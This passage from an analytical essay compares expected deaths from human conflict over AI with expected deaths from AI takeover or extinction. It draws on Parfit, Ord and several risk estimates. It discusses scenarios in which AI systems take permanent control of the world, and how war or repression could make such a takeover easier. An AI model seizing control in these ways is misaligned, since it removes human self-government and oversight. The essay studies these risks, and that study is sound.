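| 10 percent | 5 percent | 41 million | Extinction |
| 14 percent | 5 percent | 57 million | Extinction |
| 40 percent | 5 percent | 164 million | Equal |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 164 million | Equal |
| 14 percent | 20 percent | 230 million | Conflict |

The order reverses when the chance of conflict times the share of people killed is greater than the chance of extinction. For the conflict in the first row, expected deaths are equal at a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, and the order reverses below that.

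Even the 5 percent in the first row would be 410 million people. The Second World War killed around 3 percent of the world's population, and a conflict on that scale would need a 67 percent chance to match the expected deaths from a 2 percent chance of extinction. A conflict that killed 20 percent would be close to the upper end of what Greenblatt expected from a large nuclear war. So if the chance of extinction is 2 percent, a conflict would usually have to involve nuclear weapons, or something as deadly, to be the greater danger. It would have to be far worse if the chance is over 10 percent, as Hubinger believes, but war would be the greater worry if the chance is one in a thousand.

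### What expected deaths leave out

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, and human civilisation might last vastly longer than it has so far. He thought most people would say the opposite. They would be right if only deaths counted, since the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people today and the second only 82 million more.

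Future lives can change the comparison completely. About 130 million people are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction would prevent 130 billion births. A 2 percent chance of extinction would then cost about 2.8 billion lives in expectation:

0.02 × (8.2 billion + 130 billion) ≈ 2.8 billion

A 10 percent chance of a conflict from which humanity recovers can't mean more than about 820 million expected deaths, even if the conflict would kill nearly everyone. If a single catastrophe has more expected deaths than that, no death toll could make the conflict the greater danger.

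This conclusion assumes that future people matter as much as living ones, which many people reject. It also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. A reader commenting on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, pointed out that preventing extinction only delays it unless the danger later falls. If humanity faced a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, it could expect about 100 more years and 13 billion more births. A 2 percent chance of extinction now would then mean an expected loss of about 420 million lives. A conflict with a 10 percent chance of happening would match that expected loss if it killed about half of humanity.

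Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors recover. Hutchinson thinks humanity could survive shocks that killed the vast majority of people. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technology, as long as enough remains for a viable future. But *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues that catastrophes involving AI are much harder to recover from than others. One possible reason is that the survivors of a war over AI might still face the systems that helped cause it. No modern society has lost 99 percent of its people, so it is hard to justify confidence that the survivors would or would not recover.

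Counting deaths also leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. Of the 46 percent in Christiano's list, 20 points involve most people dying. The larger share, 26 points, covers takeovers that most people survive and other permanent mistakes. Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) compared AI with groups of past events and also found AI control of the world far more likely than extinction, though he called this a rough exercise.

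The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, estimated a chance of perhaps 80 percent or more that the human species would survive past 2100 after losing power to AI. He expects AI to spread into space in essentially all such cases, so he sees AI safety as mainly about who guides the future. If outcomes were ranked by expected deaths, a peaceful but permanent loss of control would count as less serious than a small war. Anyone who values self-government has to give it a separate weight, which can't be calculated.

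### How conflict changes the chance of a takeover

One of these risks can also increase the other. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. His main example was war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if such a war were impossible. Since he put the total risk at one in six, that tenth is about 1.7 percentage points.

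A war could help AI systems take over, because governments might skip safety tests, connect AI to more weapons and stop sharing warnings with their rivals. One participant in the discussion of Hutchinson's essay suggested that repression could also make a takeover easier, because a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power might hand it more control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to control AI and to recover from a catastrophe, so a war that wrecked them would make a disaster more likely and longer-lasting.

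An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 percent in peacetime and 20 percent after a conflict, and the chance of a conflict is again 10 percent. The overall chance of a takeover is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

The possibility of conflict raises the probability of takeover by 1 percentage point. If a takeover kills half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimated, that increase adds 41 million expected deaths. The conflict itself also caused 41 million in the first illustration, so leaving out its effect on takeover would miss half of the expected deaths.

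Resistance could have the opposite effect. Suppose an uprising against AI control lowers the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the uprising saves 2.5 percent of people in expectation, or about 205 million. It reduces expected deaths overall if it kills fewer people than that. An uprising that killed 5 percent would kill more people than it saved, though some people might still accept those deaths to avoid a permanent loss of control.

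People deciding whether to resist would not know any of these numbers, and a failed revolt could make a takeover more likely. Some measures avoid this dilemma. Greenblatt notes that steps that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still save people from earlier failed attempts. For example, better defences against engineered germs would protect people from a desperate AI, a terrorist group or a government at war, and people could build them without starting a fight.
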